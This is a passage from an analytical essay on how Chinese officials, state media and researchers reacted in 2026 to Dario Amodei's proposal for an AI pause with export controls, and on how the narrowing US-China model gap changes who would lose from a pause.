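| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors | Accusation of motive |
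| Liu Shaoshan, AI researcher in Shenzhen | Alarm about AI raises barriers and valuations, and talk of a China threat serves American geopolitics | Accusation of motive |
| Foreign Ministry | Fearmongering and confrontation disrupt global governance of AI | Objection on other grounds |
| Commerce Ministry | The United States is pursuing hegemony or monopoly in AI | Complaint about US technology policy |

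Four of the six reactions in the table are accusations about motive, but they are not independent. One newspaper wrote the editorial and chose the experts, and it had already taken a position. The search for reactions was also short and did not look specifically for sympathetic ones. The table shows that the accusation had become respectable in the state press, but not what share of Chinese experts believed it.

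The two ministries were more restrained than the newspaper. China and the United States were preparing for talks on AI safety and for a meeting between Trump and Xi on 24 September. That may explain why the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, when asked about the essay, said that all sides should work together. His word "fearmongering" suggests bad faith, but he did not say what Americans hoped to gain by it.

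It is less clear what the Commerce Ministry was responding to. Stan reports that it called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Castillo and Chan instead connect the ministry's complaint about an American "monopoly" to a warning by American security agencies that Chinese developers were distilling American models. If Stan is right, the ministry treated a company executive's personal essay as evidence of what the American state wanted.

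Liu Shaoshan, one of the three experts and a former colleague of Amodei, argued that technology companies profit in the short term from making AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security or the future of civilization, he said, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which gives it more political influence, keeps competitors out and raises its share price. His argument would apply to any alarming statement by an AI company, including one that did not mention China.

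Some Chinese critics distrusted the Americans who warned about AI but did not dismiss the danger. Liu said that people should take the long-term risks seriously. The *Global Times* editorial warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Xiao urged the two governments to manage shared risks together in the same month that she accused Amodei of protecting his company.

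Chinese critics also took much of their case against Amodei from Western sources. The article that quoted the three experts cited the BBC, the Associated Press, *The Atlantic* and Palihapitiya on the self-interest of AI companies. The Fudan University researchers had relied on American critics in the same way in June. Chinese writers who accuse Anthropic of greed are often repeating an argument made in San Francisco, adding only the claim that China is the victim.

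In 2023 Zhou Hongyi argued that China was too far behind to worry, but nobody in the table made a similar argument three years later.

One reaction from a Chinese laboratory fits none of the four kinds. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu imagined one future in which AI makes everybody much better off and another in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves. He asked readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic always controlled the most advanced AI, and said that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the technology cheaply and openly.

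He distrusted Anthropic's power, but the translated passages contain no claim about why anyone wanted a slowdown. He did not enjoy the race. He expected AI to match his skill at writing low-level code within a year, and wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would end his career anyway. He carried on for much the same reason given in the American employees' letter, that nobody can slow down alone without falling behind.

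### How a narrower gap changes the argument

By 2026 the best Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones. In March the leading American model was 2.7% ahead of its closest Chinese competitor, or 39 points on the scale used in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to Hajdari. Hajdari puts the gap in May 2023 at more than 1,300 points. The gap has clearly narrowed since then, but that figure is probably a mistake. If 39 points is 2.7%, the leading models score around 1,450, and a gap of 1,300 would have left the best Chinese model of 2023 with almost no points.

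The smaller gap between American and Chinese models changes who would lose from a pause. In 2023 a six-month halt at GPT-4's level would have let Chinese companies keep working, because their models were below that level. When they are only a few months behind, a halt at the level of the best American model soon stops them too, unless they ignore it and take the lead.

Both governments therefore had more to fear from a pause in 2026. China could lose if a pause bound its companies, because they were close enough to win, and the United States could lose if it didn't bind them. Amodei's second step, taken alone, would have slowed American companies and left Chinese ones free, so Leavy's complaint about a gift to China is understandable. The chip controls were meant to prevent that result, but they were also why the *Global Times* could call the plan containment.

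The newspaper's change of tone fits this account. In April 2023 its Chinese edition reported the pause letter calmly, but in September 2026 it attacked a milder proposal as a plot. The most obvious reason is Amodei's demand for export controls, since the 2023 letter contained no such demand. But China's position had also changed, and the new proposal came from the head of a leading American company rather than a non-profit. The newspaper's coverage alone cannot show how much each of these mattered.
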